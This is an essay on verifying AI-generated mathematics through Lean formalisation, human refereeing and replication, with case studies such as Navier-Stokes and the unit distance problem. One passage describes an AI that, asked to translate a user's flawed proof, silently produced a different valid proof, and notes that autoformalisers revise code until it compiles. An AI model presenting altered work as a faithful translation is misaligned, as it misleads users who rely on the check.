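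Small error rates add up quickly over many definitions. If a statement depends on 200 definitions, each with a 99.5% chance of being right, and the errors are independent, the chance that all 200 are right is 0.995^200, or about 37%.

### Whether a proof is evidence for its statement

Buzzard thinks that by far the strongest evidence for the accuracy of Axiom's statement is that Axiom's code proves it. This is a good argument for the classification, even though it sounds circular. Suppose the code defined the wrong group in place of the Monster, the largest sporadic group. The real Monster would then be a finite simple group missing from the list, so the statement would be false and could have no valid proof. The same is true of any mistake that drops a group from the list.

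The argument fails for mistakes that add too much. If the definition of one family admitted every finite group, the theorem would be trivial, and Lean would still accept its proof. A single spurious entry would do less harm, because the theorem would still be true, though slightly weaker than the one mathematicians know.

It also matters whether people already believed the theorem. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI system writes 100 formal statements. Of these, 80 are faithful, and mistakes make 10 false and 10 trivially true. A prover proves all 10 trivial statements. If the theorems have known human proofs, it might also prove 90% of the faithful statements, or 72. Of the 82 proved statements, 72 are then faithful, so a proof raises the chance that a statement is faithful from 80% to about 88%.

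If the 100 statements are instead about famous open problems, the prover might succeed on only 1% of the faithful ones. It would still prove all 10 trivial ones, so the chance that a proved statement is faithful would fall to 0.8 in 10.8, or about 7%. A proof of an open problem is therefore a reason to suspect the formal statement if nobody has read it. Axiom's proof avoids this difficulty because mathematicians had accepted the classification long before it.

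### Lean code that proves a different theorem

About 290 of OpenAI's October results came with Lean code. Buzzard reports that the code for around 38 of them, or 13%, does not state the paper's main theorem. Paper 194, for example, claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra that had been open since 1960. Its Lean code instead proves Corollary 5.4, which Buzzard considers impressive. OpenAI never said that the code covered the main theorems, and Buzzard has the impression that it published some formalisations before they were finished.

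These 38 are incomplete rather than wrong. But a mathematician who trusts a paper more because it comes with Lean code would be mistaken about the main theorem roughly one time in eight. Readers can avoid this mistake by comparing the final theorem in the code with the one in the abstract.

A formal statement can also match the official version of a problem and still miss what people wanted to know. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced that some 10,000 AI agents had solved the Navier-Stokes problem, one of the Clay Mathematics Institute's million-dollar prize problems. The Navier-Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and the problem asks whether a smooth flow can "blow up", or become infinitely fast at some point. Quanta Magazine reported that a check in Lean had given mathematicians confidence in the result. Formalising and verifying the proof took another 17 hours, according to The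 Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof*.

The description of the Lean code in OpenAI's *NavierStokesAndEuler* lists two theorems about the Navier–Stokes equations. In both, for some smooth starting conditions and some smooth external force, no smooth solution lasts forever. One theorem concerns unlimited space and corresponds to option C in Clay's official description of the problem. The other concerns space that repeats periodically and corresponds to option D.

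Most experts had been thinking about a fluid with no external force. Howlett reports in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* that three mathematicians have since proved that OpenAI's method can't be extended to that case. Whether such a fluid can blow up is still unknown. The mathematician Luis Silvestre told Howlett that the Clay problem was settled but the most important problem was not. No test of the Lean code could have revealed that most experts had a different problem in mind, because the code does state option C.

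### When the paper and the code contain different proofs

Even if the formal statement is right, the proof in the code may differ from the proof in the paper. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, argue that a Lean check may therefore give no confidence in the written argument. They are discussing autoformalisation, in which an AI translates ordinary mathematical text into a formal language.

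Their simplest example is a cubic polynomial:

*p*(*x*) = *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1

The theorem is that *p*(*x*) is never negative when *x* is at least −1. A user gave ChatGPT a proof based on the factorisation (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)² and asked for the same argument in Lean. That factorisation is wrong, because at *x* = 0 it gives −1, but *p*(0) is 1. The correct one is (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), which makes the theorem obvious, since a square is never negative and *x* + 1 is at least 0. ChatGPT found the correct factorisation and returned a valid Lean proof. Anyone who took this proof as confirmation of the user's argument would have accepted a false step.

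In this example the system did what most users would want. It had to produce something that Lean accepts, and Lean would have rejected any faithful translation of the wrong argument. Bastounis and colleagues point out that an AI system working this way will revise its code until it compiles, whether or not the reasoning still resembles the original text.

They found two such differences in the Navier-Stokes proof. The first is in Lemma 8.6, which has to undo a differentiation of a function *F*. To control the first *m* derivatives of the answer, the paper requires *m* + 4 derivatives of *F*, and the Lean code requires *m* + 5:

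- Paper: size of the answer's first *m* derivatives ≤ constant × size of *F*'s first *m* + 4 derivatives
- Lean: size of the answer's first *m* derivatives ≤ constant × size of *F*'s first *m* + 5 derivatives

Both arguments break *F* into waves and add up their contributions. Four extra derivatives make the contribution of a wave of frequency *k* shrink like 1/*k*⁴, but undoing the differentiation can multiply it by *k*, giving 1/*k*³. The waves are on a two-dimensional surface, so the number with frequency near *k* grows in proportion to *k*. The total is therefore roughly the sum of *k* × 1/*k*³, or 1/*k*², which is finite. The Lean proof uses one more derivative and gets 1/*k*⁴ for each wave.

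The Lean estimate is weaker because it requires more information about *F*. This doesn't affect the final theorem, because the functions in it are smooth and so have every derivative the estimate needs. It would matter to a mathematician who wanted to use the lemma for a function with only *m* + 4 derivatives. The hand calculation above suggests that the paper's stronger version is also right, but the Lean code does not check that version.

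The other difference is in a bound on the effect of pressure far from the centre of the flow, a step towards showing that two solutions must be identical. The paper cites a known theorem about a type of integral operator. The Lean proof instead uses more elementary tools, and its bound depends on both the size of the difference between the two flows and how sharply that difference varies from place to place. The paper's bound depends only on the size, and rearranging the Lean bound is not enough to obtain it.

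The standing of each claim is then as follows:

| Claim | What supports it |
|---|---|
| Blow-up with an external force | The Lean proof |
| The lemma with *m* + 5 derivatives | The Lean proof |
| The lemma with *m* + 4 derivatives | The written argument only |
| The pressure bound in the paper | The written argument only |
| Blow-up without an external force | Nothing yet |

Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code shows the theorem to be correct, and they don't claim that OpenAI's written proof is wrong. They conclude that the paper needs the same refereeing as any other, which is reasonable but less damaging to OpenAI than their title suggests. OpenAI says the code contains formalisations of the "results" in its papers, which doesn't imply that the arguments match line by line. Mathematicians can still cite the blow-up theorem, but anyone who hopes to adapt the method to another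 equation, or to learn why the fluid blows up, has to treat the paper as unchecked.

A good remedy is to make the Lean proof itself easier to read, as Anthropic did with the readable edition of Alpöge's proof. People then read the same text that Lean checks, apart from any comments, which Lean ignores. Translating the proof back into prose instead would not solve the problem, because somebody would have to check the translation.

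### Whether an AI could always translate faithfully

Bastounis and colleagues also make the theoretical claim that faithful autoformalisation is "harder than any computational problem". Suppose a textbook defines *n* as the smallest natural number for which the equation *x* + *y* = *n* has no solution in natural numbers. It then defines *r* as 1/(*n* + 1) and states that (*r* + 1)² = *r*² + 2*r* + 1. The algebra is correct, but *x* = *n* and *y* = 0 always solve the equation, so no such *n* exists and *r* is undefined.

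An AI system can still translate the textbook's statement into code that compiles. Lean's function for the smallest member of a set of natural numbers returns 0 if the set is empty, a definition that the textbook never gave. That makes *n* = 0 and *r* = 1, and Lean confirms that 4 = 1 + 2 + 1.

This equation is easy to analyze, but a textbook could use any polynomial equation in its place. Bastounis and colleagues prove that with nine or more unknowns, no program can always tell whether *n* exists, even if it is given the answer to every case of the halting problem. The halting problem is to determine whether a given computer program ever stops, and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can always do this. More elaborate definitions make the task harder still, without limit.

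The theorem applies to a translator that must always answer and never make a mistake. It sets no limit on how often a translator can be right on ordinary textbooks, whose authors usually show that a number exists before using it. Human mathematicians have no general method for deciding whether *n* exists either, yet they translate mathematics into Lean successfully. A translator can also write "such an *n* exists" into the formal statement as a separate claim for a prover to settle, which would preserve the text's meaning without anyone having to know whether the text is true.

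The example is still a useful warning about default values. In Lean, 1 divided by 0 is 0, and so is 2 − 3 in the natural numbers. Anyone reading a formal statement should check what each division, subtraction, and "smallest" or "largest" in it returns when the usual answer doesn't exist.

### How often translations go wrong

In spring 2026 Meta announced that its AI had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, producing about 45,000 declarations in about 500,000 lines. Bastounis and colleagues quote several people in the Lean community who read parts of the code. For one book, Meta had reported formalising 56% of the target statements. Jack McCarthy could not find a formalised statement without a fatal error and put the true figure at 0%. Brian Nugent looked at the algebraic geometry book, for which Meta reported about 60%, and found that the AI had proved the results already in Mathlib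 and failed on everything else.

The critics chose these two books themselves, so their harsh verdicts don't give an error rate for all 26 books, and later systems may do much better. But the verdicts show that the share of statements "formalised" can be much higher than the share formalised correctly. Meta's project had checked whether its translations were faithful, but mostly by using other AI systems.

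Automatic reviewers remain popular. *LeanFlow* (Milikić, Guilloud and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which an AI reviewer approves each formal statement or sends it back for redrafting before the search for a proof begins. Reviewing first is sensible because it avoids proving statements that nobody wanted. But approval from such a reviewer is weak evidence that a statement says what was claimed until someone has measured how many bad statements the reviewer approves.

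AI systems are more useful for finding mismatches than for ruling them out. GPT-6 Astra took less than four minutes to describe the difference between four and five derivatives and locate it in both texts. Bastounis and colleagues could then confirm it by reading those passages. When an AI system reports that the paper and the code agree, experts have no particular passage to check.

A specialist can estimate a library's error rate by comparing a random sample of its statements with their sources, as referees could do for OpenAI's papers. If all 20 statements in a sample are correct, the true error rate is probably below 14%. Sampling doesn't work for a single theorem that depends on every definition beneath it, because one bad definition may invalidate it.

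### Ways to test a formal statement

One quick test of a formal statement is to look for an easy proof or refutation. In January 2026, Freeman asked the Lean forum about a rumoured Lean proof of the Navier-Stokes problem (*Budden's claims about Navier Stokes*, Freeman, 2026), and the discussion turned to a public formal statement that the proof was supposed to use. The statement offered two alternatives, that smooth solutions exist or that they break down. Tomas Skrivan noticed that the first required a solution's end time, an ordinary real number, to equal infinity, which is impossible. Mirek Olšák refuted that alternative in a few lines. He then refuted the other with a "solution" on an empty region of space, where the equations hold because there is no point at which they could fail.

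Olšák finished less than four hours after Skrivan first questioned the statement. Someone who knew no fluid dynamics could see that something was wrong, because the two alternatives can't both be false. In the same discussion, Jason Rute said he was not very worried about prize problems, which the community would scrutinise at once, but was much more worried about minor theorems that few people would look at.

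Checking special cases is another easy test. Substituting 0 into Buzzard's version of Fermat's theorem exposes its error, and asking whether 1 is prime exposes the error in Sonny's definition. For the classification of finite simple groups, one could require a Lean proof that each sporadic group has the right number of elements. Each of the 26 sporadic groups is the only finite simple group of its size, and the smallest has 7,920 elements. If Lean accepted proofs that all 26 definitions give simple groups of the right sizes, mathematicians would hardly need to read those definitions. For the Monster, which has about 8 × 10^53 elements, such a proof would be a serious project.

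One can also derive a known consequence that is easier to read than the theorem. Volunteers derived Robin's inequality from Alpöge's theorem. It says that for every whole number *n* above 5,040,

sum of the divisors of *n* < 1.781 × *n* × ln(ln *n*)

where ln is the natural logarithm and 1.781 is a rounded constant. The limit of 5,040 matters, because for that number the left side is 19,344 and the right side about 19,237. A reader can check the formal version of this inequality without trusting Mathlib's definition of the zeta function at all. Since the inequality is equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis, a mistake that had made Alpöge's theorem trivial would almost certainly have prevented the volunteers from deriving it.

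For a theorem with no such consequence, two people can write the formal statement separately and then prove in Lean that their versions are equivalent. An author who formalises their own theorem knows what they meant. UW PLSE's *Autoformalizing Double Rounding* (2026) describes a researcher who decided to double-check their theorems about number formats by formalising them, shortly before they had to respond to reviewers. But an author may read their intended meaning into the code, so the other version should come from somebody who has seen only the prose.

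The two people should prove the equivalence without using a proof of the theorem itself. In logic any two true statements are equivalent, so anyone with a Lean proof of Fermat's last theorem can also prove in Lean that the theorem is equivalent to 2 + 2 = 4. The two people can avoid this problem by comparing their definitions, for instance by checking that their two versions of "prime" agree for every number. As with proof checkers, a second version helps only if the two people make different mistakes. Two newcomers who both forget that Lean's natural numbers include 0 could write the same false version of Fermat's theorem, as could two copies of one AI model.

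## Refereeing by people

More than half of OpenAI's October papers had no Lean code in mid-November, and some of the existing code proved a different theorem from the one in the abstract. For such results, the strongest available check is usually a specialist reading the proof. Mathematicians have relied on this check for well over a century but have hardly measured how often it works.

### What a referee does

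A journal editor sends a new paper to one or two specialists, who work unpaid and usually stay anonymous. The editor asks them whether the theorem is correct, new and interesting enough to publish. Checking correctness takes by far the longest, so a busy referee is most tempted to skimp on it. The number theorist Melvyn Nathanson complained in 2008 that many referees read the introduction and the statements of the results, glance at the proofs, and recommend publication if everything looks all right. Others check every line, and readers of the published paper can't tell which kind of referee it had.

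Computational Complexity's *Our Days Are Numbered* (2025) notes that some papers have long, very specialised proofs and few qualified people willing to check them carefully. Lance Fortnow, who co-writes the blog, assumes a new proof is wrong until it convinces him. But he admits in the blog's *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026) that he gave up on fully understanding several famous results in his own field, even after hearing their authors lecture on them. He instead trusted the authors and whoever else had read the papers.

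Part of a referee's confidence comes from outside the text. Emily Riehl of Johns Hopkins University argued in Lean Zulip's *Discussion* (2025) that human proofs are more reliable than they look on the page. Somebody can often supply a missing step, and the theorem is often true even when the written proof contains a mistake. An author who has worked on a problem for years has usually tested the claim in ways the paper doesn't mention. A referee can't assume the same about a proof that an AI system wrote in an afternoon.

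### Errors that survive publication

In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours suffice for any map. Mathematicians accepted it for eleven years, until Percy Heawood found the flaw. Vladimir Voevodsky, who won the Fields Medal, published a theorem with Mikhail Kapranov in 1991. Carlos Simpson announced a counterexample in 1998, but Voevodsky believed the proof until 2013.

Referees still miss errors in prominent claims. In 2025 a computer science journal published a paper claiming to prove that P is not equal to NP. In *Comment on "SAT Requires Exhaustive Search"*, Allender and Williams (2025) objected that the argument makes an unwarranted assumption about every possible algorithm for the problem and falls far short of a proof. Computational Complexity (2025) printed a call for the publisher to investigate how the paper had passed peer review. The paper's authors have published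 a reply.

Such cases don't show how often published papers contain mistakes. The computer scientist Leslie Lamport wrote in the 1990s that perhaps a third of published mathematics papers do, including false theorems, but he called his evidence anecdotal.

Medical journals have tested reviewers by planting errors in papers. In 2008 Sara Schroter and colleagues reported sending 607 reviewers for the *British Medical Journal* papers with nine major errors each. Reviewers found an average of 2.58 errors, or 29%, in the first paper. Ten years earlier, Fiona Godlee and colleagues had planted eight weaknesses in a paper, and reviewers commented on an average of two.

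There seems to be no comparable experiment in mathematics. A mathematician who checks that each line follows from the last should do better than 29%, because a medical reviewer can't rerun the trial. One who only glances at the proofs may do worse.

### What a clean report is worth

Suppose 20% of papers like the one under review contain a fatal error, and the referee catches 80% of fatal errors and never objects to a correct proof. Of 1,000 papers, 200 are wrong. The referee catches 160 of these and passes the other 40, as well as the 800 correct papers. So of the 840 papers that get a clean report, 40 are wrong, or about 5%.

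In general, if *d* is the share of errors the referee catches, then

odds of error after a clean report = odds of error before × (1 − *d*)

Here the odds fall from 1 to 4 to 1 to 20. The benefit depends heavily on *d*:

| Share of errors caught | 2% wrong beforehand | 20% wrong beforehand | 50% wrong beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.4% | 15% | 41% |
| 80% | 0.4% | 5% | 17% |
| 95% | 0.1% | 1.2% | 5% |

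A clean report from a referee no better than the medical reviewers barely lowers the chance of error. But for the October paper without Lean code, which started with about a 10% chance of error, a clean report from a referee who catches 80% of errors would reduce it to about 2%.

A second referee who also catches 80% of errors would multiply the odds by 0.2 again, but, as with proof checkers, only if the two miss errors independently. If the fifth that the first referee misses are too subtle for any specialist to see, the second report doesn't lower the odds any further.

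Anyone relying on a clean report should ask what the referee read. If errors are equally likely in all five sections of a paper, a referee who read two carefully and skimmed the rest can't have caught much more than 40% of them.

AI writing probably lowers *d*. In *Mathematics in the age of AI*, a lecture to the International Congress of Mathematicians, Tao (2026) observes that human authors leave traces where they struggled, such as an apologetic remark or an unusually careful lemma, and readers learn from these where to slow down. AI systems make the hard steps look as easy as the routine ones, and often write at length about trivial points but say little about the new idea. A referee who reads such a paper with even attention will give too little to the places where an error is likely.

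### The four-colour theorem

Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem in 1976. They assumed that some map needs five colours and considered the smallest such map. They showed by hand that it must contain at least one of nearly 2,000 arrangements of regions. They then used over a thousand hours of computer calculation to show that the map can't contain any of them. So no such map exists, and four colours are enough.

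The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko objected in 1979 that no mathematician could look over the whole computer-assisted proof of the four-color theorem and see that it works. He thought the computer's part was closer to an experiment, and that anyone who accepted the theorem had changed what "proof" means. Paul Teller replied the following year that looking over a proof is how people check it, not what makes it a proof. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker added that mathematicians had always trusted long calculations partly because experience had shown the methods to be reliable.

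Teller's answer seems right, but a proof that nobody can survey still needs some other check. The part Appel and Haken had done by hand was a weaker point than the computer. In 1981 Ulrich Schmidt, a student in Aachen, examined about 40% of that part and found a significant error. If errors were spread evenly, the rest might have contained one or two more. Appel and Haken repaired the error and published a corrected account in 1989.

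Four other mathematicians tried to read the original proof, gave up, and wrote their own along the same lines. Their proof, published in 1997, used 633 arrangements. Georges Gonthier produced a formal version in 2005 with the proof assistant now called Rocq.

### The Kepler conjecture

In 1998 Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, that no arrangement of equal spheres is denser than the one grocers use to stack oranges. The proof consisted of about 300 pages of text and about three gigabytes of programs and data. The *Annals of Mathematics* appointed twelve referees, who worked on it for about four years. Their chairman, Gábor Fejes Tóth, reported in 2003 that they were 99% certain the proof was correct but couldn't certify all the computer calculations, and the editor told Hales that the referees had run out of energy.

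The 99% expressed how sure the referees felt, and nobody had a hundred similar proofs to check that figure against. The journal published the proof anyway, and Hales started the formal version that he and his colleagues finished in 2014. While rewriting the proof for the computer, they published a list of corrections to the original, none of which overturned the theorem.

The referees were right, and further reading would probably not have made them much more than 99% certain. Twelve willing experts had already exhausted themselves over four years on a proof that a human had written and could explain to them.

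### Proof as a social process

Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued in 1979 that refereeing is only the start of how mathematicians come to believe a theorem. Other people then read the proof, explain it to colleagues, simplify it and use it in their own work, which is likely to expose a mistake. They quoted Stanisław Ulam's estimate that mathematicians publish 200,000 theorems a year, most of which nobody takes up. Those theorems never get this testing, whichever journal publishes them.

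They argued against the formal verification of software. They wrote that proofs about programs are long and dull, so nobody would read them or pass them on, and nobody should believe them. Edsger Dijkstra, a leading advocate of verification, dismissed the article as "a political pamphlet from the middle ages". Another reader wrote to the journal that a theorem either follows from its axioms or doesn't, and an election can't settle which.

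That letter is correct about truth, but De Millo and his colleagues were writing about how people find out whether a theorem is true. They have turned out to be right about ordinary written theorems, which mathematicians still trust more after others have used them. But a formal proof doesn't need readers of its own, because the same small kernel checks every proof. People can concentrate on testing the kernel and reading each theorem's statement, as they did throughout 2026.

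### The unit distance problem

OpenAI announced its disproof of the unit distance conjecture on 20 May 2026. Erdős had asked how many pairs among *n* points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. In a grid of whole-number points, each point away from the edge has 12 others exactly 5 units away. Four lie along the grid lines, and eight lie 3 steps one way and 4 the other. Shrinking the grid to a fifth of its size makes those distances 1 and gives about 6*n* pairs.

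Larger distances give even more pairs, but the gain is slow, and Erdős believed that the number of pairs could not grow much faster than *n*. The model found sets of points with at least *n*^(1+ε) pairs, for some fixed ε above zero, by replacing the whole numbers with a sequence of ever larger number systems.

Nobody can confirm this by drawing points, so somebody had to read the argument. *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) gives a version in which ε is about 6 × 10^−38. For *n*^ε to reach even 2, the number of points, *n*, would need more than 10^36 digits.

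OpenAI asked Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto to check the proof because he had some familiarity with the number theory it uses. Litt wrote that it did not take long to convince him. Will Sawin received the email at the start of a weekend. Gizmodo's *An OpenAI Model ‘Disproved’ a Famous Math Conjecture* reports that he spent the whole weekend on the problem, then decided to write up an improvement. Sawin saw that the construction could use a single prime where the model had used many.

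The companion paper then gave a complete proof in a few pages, using this idea and a different family of number systems. Its nine authors called the model's original argument valid but needlessly subtle in places. Their joint authorship doesn't mean that each of them checked the whole proof, however. Timothy Gowers, one of the nine, said in the paper that he lacked the background in number theory to assess the proof in detail, though he would have recommended it to the *Annals* without hesitation. Another author, Victor Wang, thought people might have been less willing to check the details if the final argument had been a bit longer.

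Kevin Buzzard said that he knew many of the mathematicians who vouched for the result and trusted a few of them. In Xena's *Human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled* (2026) he describes how formalisation in Lean later confirmed their judgement. Six days after the announcement, the company Logical Intelligence had formalised the argument except for a deep theorem of number theory, whose proof takes over a hundred pages. On 26 June, about a month after the mathematicians had vouched for the result, Boris Alexeev of OpenAI released a complete formalisation in 1.2 million lines.

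### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

The 3-SAT problem is to choose yes or no for each of *n* variables so that every condition on a list holds, where each condition involves three variables. Trying every combination takes 2^*n* steps. Under the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which dates from 1999, the number of steps any method needs must grow at least like 2^(*cn*) for some fixed *c* above zero.

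OpenAI announced a faster algorithm on 26 October 2026, with a Lean proof of a slightly weaker bound that still refutes the hypothesis. The exponent in the algorithm's running time is roughly *n* × log log *n* / √(log *n*), which eventually falls below *cn* for every positive *c*. Anthropic released its own paper soon after OpenAI's announcement.

Szeider (2026), in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that the algorithm tries every possibility unless the input has at least 2^131,071 variables and clauses, a number with over 39,000 digits, so no experiment on a computer could test whether it is faster. The note is a good example of a report with a clear scope. Szeider works out the threshold and finds that the Lean statement expresses the intended claim, but expressly does not judge the proof.

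Other specialists rewrote the argument. By 28 October Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had each posted a proof that gave up the best bound for simplicity, according to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Fortnow, writing there, had not verified the result but thought it safe to assume that the hypothesis was false. OpenAI had arranged for three experts to study the proof, including Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi, who had proposed the hypothesis. Cook's *An elementary refutation of ETH* (2026) reports that a month later Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass posted an 18-page proof that they describe as elementary and self-contained.

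People also began using the result. In *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) point out that hundreds or even thousands of published theorems assumed ETH. They show how to rebuild such theorems on a weaker hypothesis from 1990. That hypothesis rules out only algorithms with an exponent below *n*^(1−ε), such as *n*^0.99. The new algorithm doesn't contradict it, because its exponent is larger than that once *n* is big enough.

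### The invariant subspace paper

When a globe spins, its axis stays in place while the rest of it moves. Mathematicians call such a part an invariant subspace. The invariant subspace problem asks whether every bounded linear operator, a well-behaved kind of transformation, on an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space has an invariant subspace that is smaller than the whole space but larger than the single point at its centre. On 2 December 2026 Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by Claude, with an operator that has none. According to the blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras, Anthropic's researchers confirmed the argument and a formal version passed computer proof checkers.

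The history of the problem shows how slow refereeing can be. Per Enflo outlined a counterexample for a wider class of spaces in the 1970s and submitted the full paper in 1981, but it was so long and complicated that it did not appear until 1987. A short paper is easier to read but can still contain a gap. In 2023 Enflo posted a much shorter argument that the answer is yes for Hilbert spaces. Specialists did not accept it, and Claude's example means that it can't be right.

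| | Unit distance | ETH | Invariant subspace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced | 20 May | 26 October | 2 December |
| Early human evidence | Outside experts read and rewrote the proof | Outside experts posted simpler proofs | The company's researchers confirmed it |
| Formal proof | Complete after five weeks | With the announcement | Reported with the paper |

### Why a simpler proof is worth more than a report

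A clean referee report means only that one reader found no mistake. A new proof can establish the theorem even if everyone missed a mistake in the original.

Suppose that after one report there is still a 5% chance that the theorem is false. A second referee who catches 80% of errors, and finds none, would reduce this to about 1%. Suppose instead that specialists look for a simpler proof, and that they would find a convincing one half the time if the theorem were true but only once in fifty attempts if it were false. Finding one would multiply the odds that the theorem is false by 0.02/0.5, or 0.04, leaving a chance of about 0.2%. These numbers are invented, but people who try to prove a false theorem their own way will usually get stuck, because it has no correct proof.

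A simpler proof also attracts more readers, and each of them can catch more errors. Many more people will read ten pages to learn a new idea than will read a hundred to check somebody else's work.

The new proof has to be independent, though. The companion paper on unit distances replaced several of the model's choices but kept its basic plan, so a mistake in that plan would have invalidated both proofs. O'Donnell and Kintali were following up on the AI papers and may have taken ideas from them. Mazor and Pass say the main ideas are their own, but they used ChatGPT extensively to explore approaches and formalise sketches. A reader judging how much a second proof adds should find the steps both proofs share and check those most carefully.

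### More papers than referees

Those three results were famous enough that experts set aside their other work for them, but most AI papers aren't. Tao reports that the main website for Erdős's problems already held dozens of AI-generated proofs in August. In a substantial number of cases, no expert had volunteered to vouch for the proof, and some submitters said they weren't qualified to do so themselves.

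When OpenAI released its 722 manuscripts in October, Fortnow (2026) wrote in *Open No More* that if they turned out to be correct, his field had advanced more in a day than in the previous three decades. If a careful report takes 40 hours, refereeing each manuscript once would take about 29,000 hours, or 16 years of full-time work for one person. The work would also be divided unevenly, because each paper needs a referee from its own small specialty.

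Many other submissions are worthless. In Science Friday's *Move over, vibe-coding. Vibe-proving is here for math* (2026), Litt said he had counted about 12 preprints in September 2025 with "Hodge conjecture" in the title or abstract, and that 11 seemed to be AI-generated nonsense. If 11 papers in 12 are wrong, a paper that passes a referee who catches 80% of errors still has about a 69% chance of being wrong. Plain nonsense is easier to catch than a subtle error, but someone still has to spend time checking it.

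Buzzard has stopped reading such papers. On 11 July 2026 a colleague sent him a 12-page AI-written counterexample to a 60-year-old question of Alexander Grothendieck's. In any ordinary group of four elements, combining four copies of the same element gives the identity element, and Grothendieck had asked whether the same holds for more general objects called group schemes. Buzzard replied that he was not reading informal AI mathematics and asked for a full translation into Lean. An AI system finished it within four hours. Buzzard then confirmed in under five minutes that the statement used only Mathlib's definitions and that the proof compiled.

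He had reason to distrust his own reading. Earlier that month he had read an AI-written account of some standard theory and missed a false claim in it. An AI tool for formalising mathematics found an explicit counterexample.

Riehl has defended a similar rule. She told Science Friday that mathematicians expect an author to post only proofs they believe, and that a language model's proofs don't come with that assurance, so people should hold them to a higher standard. On Lean Zulip, Timothy Chow worried that if admitting to AI help meant months of formalisation, many authors would lie about it. That objection was strong in November 2025, but it is much weaker where an AI system can formalise the proof in an afternoon, as one did for Grothendieck's question. In areas where Mathlib lacks the basic definitions, Buzzard's rule would still exclude good papers, and a referee may be the only option.

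Tao suggests that journals could use AI tools to filter out papers with missing references or incoherent writing, to save human attention for the rest. He doesn't believe such a filter can replace human referees. How far to rely on AI systems as referees is a separate question.

### What reading adds to a machine check

In 1985 Fortnow's adviser, Michael Sipser, gave him a handwritten proof of an important lemma by Johan Håstad. Fortnow worked through it for many hours until he felt he had checked every step. When he began to present the details, Sipser stopped him and asked for the intuition. "I had nothing," Fortnow writes. He didn't really understand the lemma until years later, when he and Sophie Laplante wrote a different proof of it.

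Fortnow had done by hand roughly what a kernel does. He had good reason to believe the lemma, but he couldn't have explained why it was true. Henry Yuen is in a similar position with a quantum computing problem he left open in 2016. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, he presumes that OpenAI's solution is correct because it reportedly has a Lean version, but he expects to need time to digest it.

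Tao quotes the mathematician William Thurston, who wrote in 1994 that success in mathematics depends on "whether what we do enables people to understand" the subject and think about it more clearly. Tao describes five stages in solving a problem: somebody finds a proof, checks it, and explains it clearly, other mathematicians absorb it into their own work, and finally it enters the textbooks in its most natural form. AI has sped up finding and checking proofs far more than the later stages, so he expects correct proofs to pile up faster than people can digest them. As a rule of thumb, he thinks authors should publish a result only if they can give a clear, expert-level talk on it. He regards a proof that no human can explain as incomplete, even if it is formally verified. At present, that would include most of the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

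This is a sensible standard for journals, but "incomplete" doesn't mean "doubtful". Once Lean has accepted a proof, understanding it mainly helps mathematicians see what else they can do with it. After studying the unit distance construction, Sawin explained why there are serious obstacles to using it for two related problems, one about the number of different distances among points and one about points in three dimensions. Melanie Matchett Wood, another of the companion paper's authors, noticed that the model's paper failed to cite closely related earlier work, which a Lean check could not have revealed either.

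## Repeating the experiment in chemistry and materials science

A careful enough referee could in principle find any mistake in a proof by reading it, but whether a recipe for a new compound works also depends on what the atoms do in the furnace. Chemistry has no equivalent of the software kernel that checks a formal proof, so somebody has to make the substance and measure it. The measurements are easy to misread, so a failed synthesis can be mistaken for a discovery.

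### From a predicted compound to a useful one

AI systems that propose new materials usually rely on a computed energy. A compound counts as stable if its atoms could not reach a lower energy by rearranging into other compounds. Public databases such as the Materials Project each list roughly 100,000 predicted stable compounds. The calculation assumes a temperature of absolute zero and compares a compound only with competing compounds that someone has thought to include. The result also varies by database. *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions* (Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues, 2026) examined 31 compounds that appear in more than one database and found that 14 were stable according to one database and unstable according to another.

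A stable compound on a computer becomes a useful new material only if several claims hold:

| Step | Claim | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | The compound is stable | The calculation omits a more stable rival, or the effect of heat |
| Synthesis | The recipe produces it | The elements form something else, or don't fully react |
| Characterisation | The product is the predicted compound | Software misreads the measurements, or overlooks an impurity |
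| Novelty | Nobody has made it before | An old paper describes it, but the database doesn't list it |
| Property | It behaves as predicted | An impurity causes the effect, or the effect is too weak to use |

If each claim had an 80% chance of being right given that the ones above it are right, there would be about a one-in-three chance that all five are right.

### Reading a diffraction pattern

Chemists usually identify a solid by powder X-ray diffraction. They grind it up, shine X-rays on it and record the angles at which the crystals reflect strongly. Atoms in a crystal lie in evenly spaced layers, and reflections from layers a distance *d* apart reinforce each other when

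λ = 2*d* sin θ

where λ is the wavelength and θ is the angle between the beam and the layers. Chemists plot the pattern against 2θ.

*Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives an example that a reader can work through. The Materials Project predicted a compound of magnesium, nickel and oxygen, Mg₃NiO₄, in which each metal has its own fixed places. Every other layer contains nickel, so the structure repeats every 4.203 ångströms (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre). With X-rays of 1.542 ångströms, sin θ is 1.542 / (2 × 4.203), or 0.183, which puts a peak at 2θ = 21.1°. If the two metals occupy the same places at random, all the layers are alike on average, so the repeat distance halves. The peak at 21.1° then disappears, and the lowest peak from these layers is at 43.0°.

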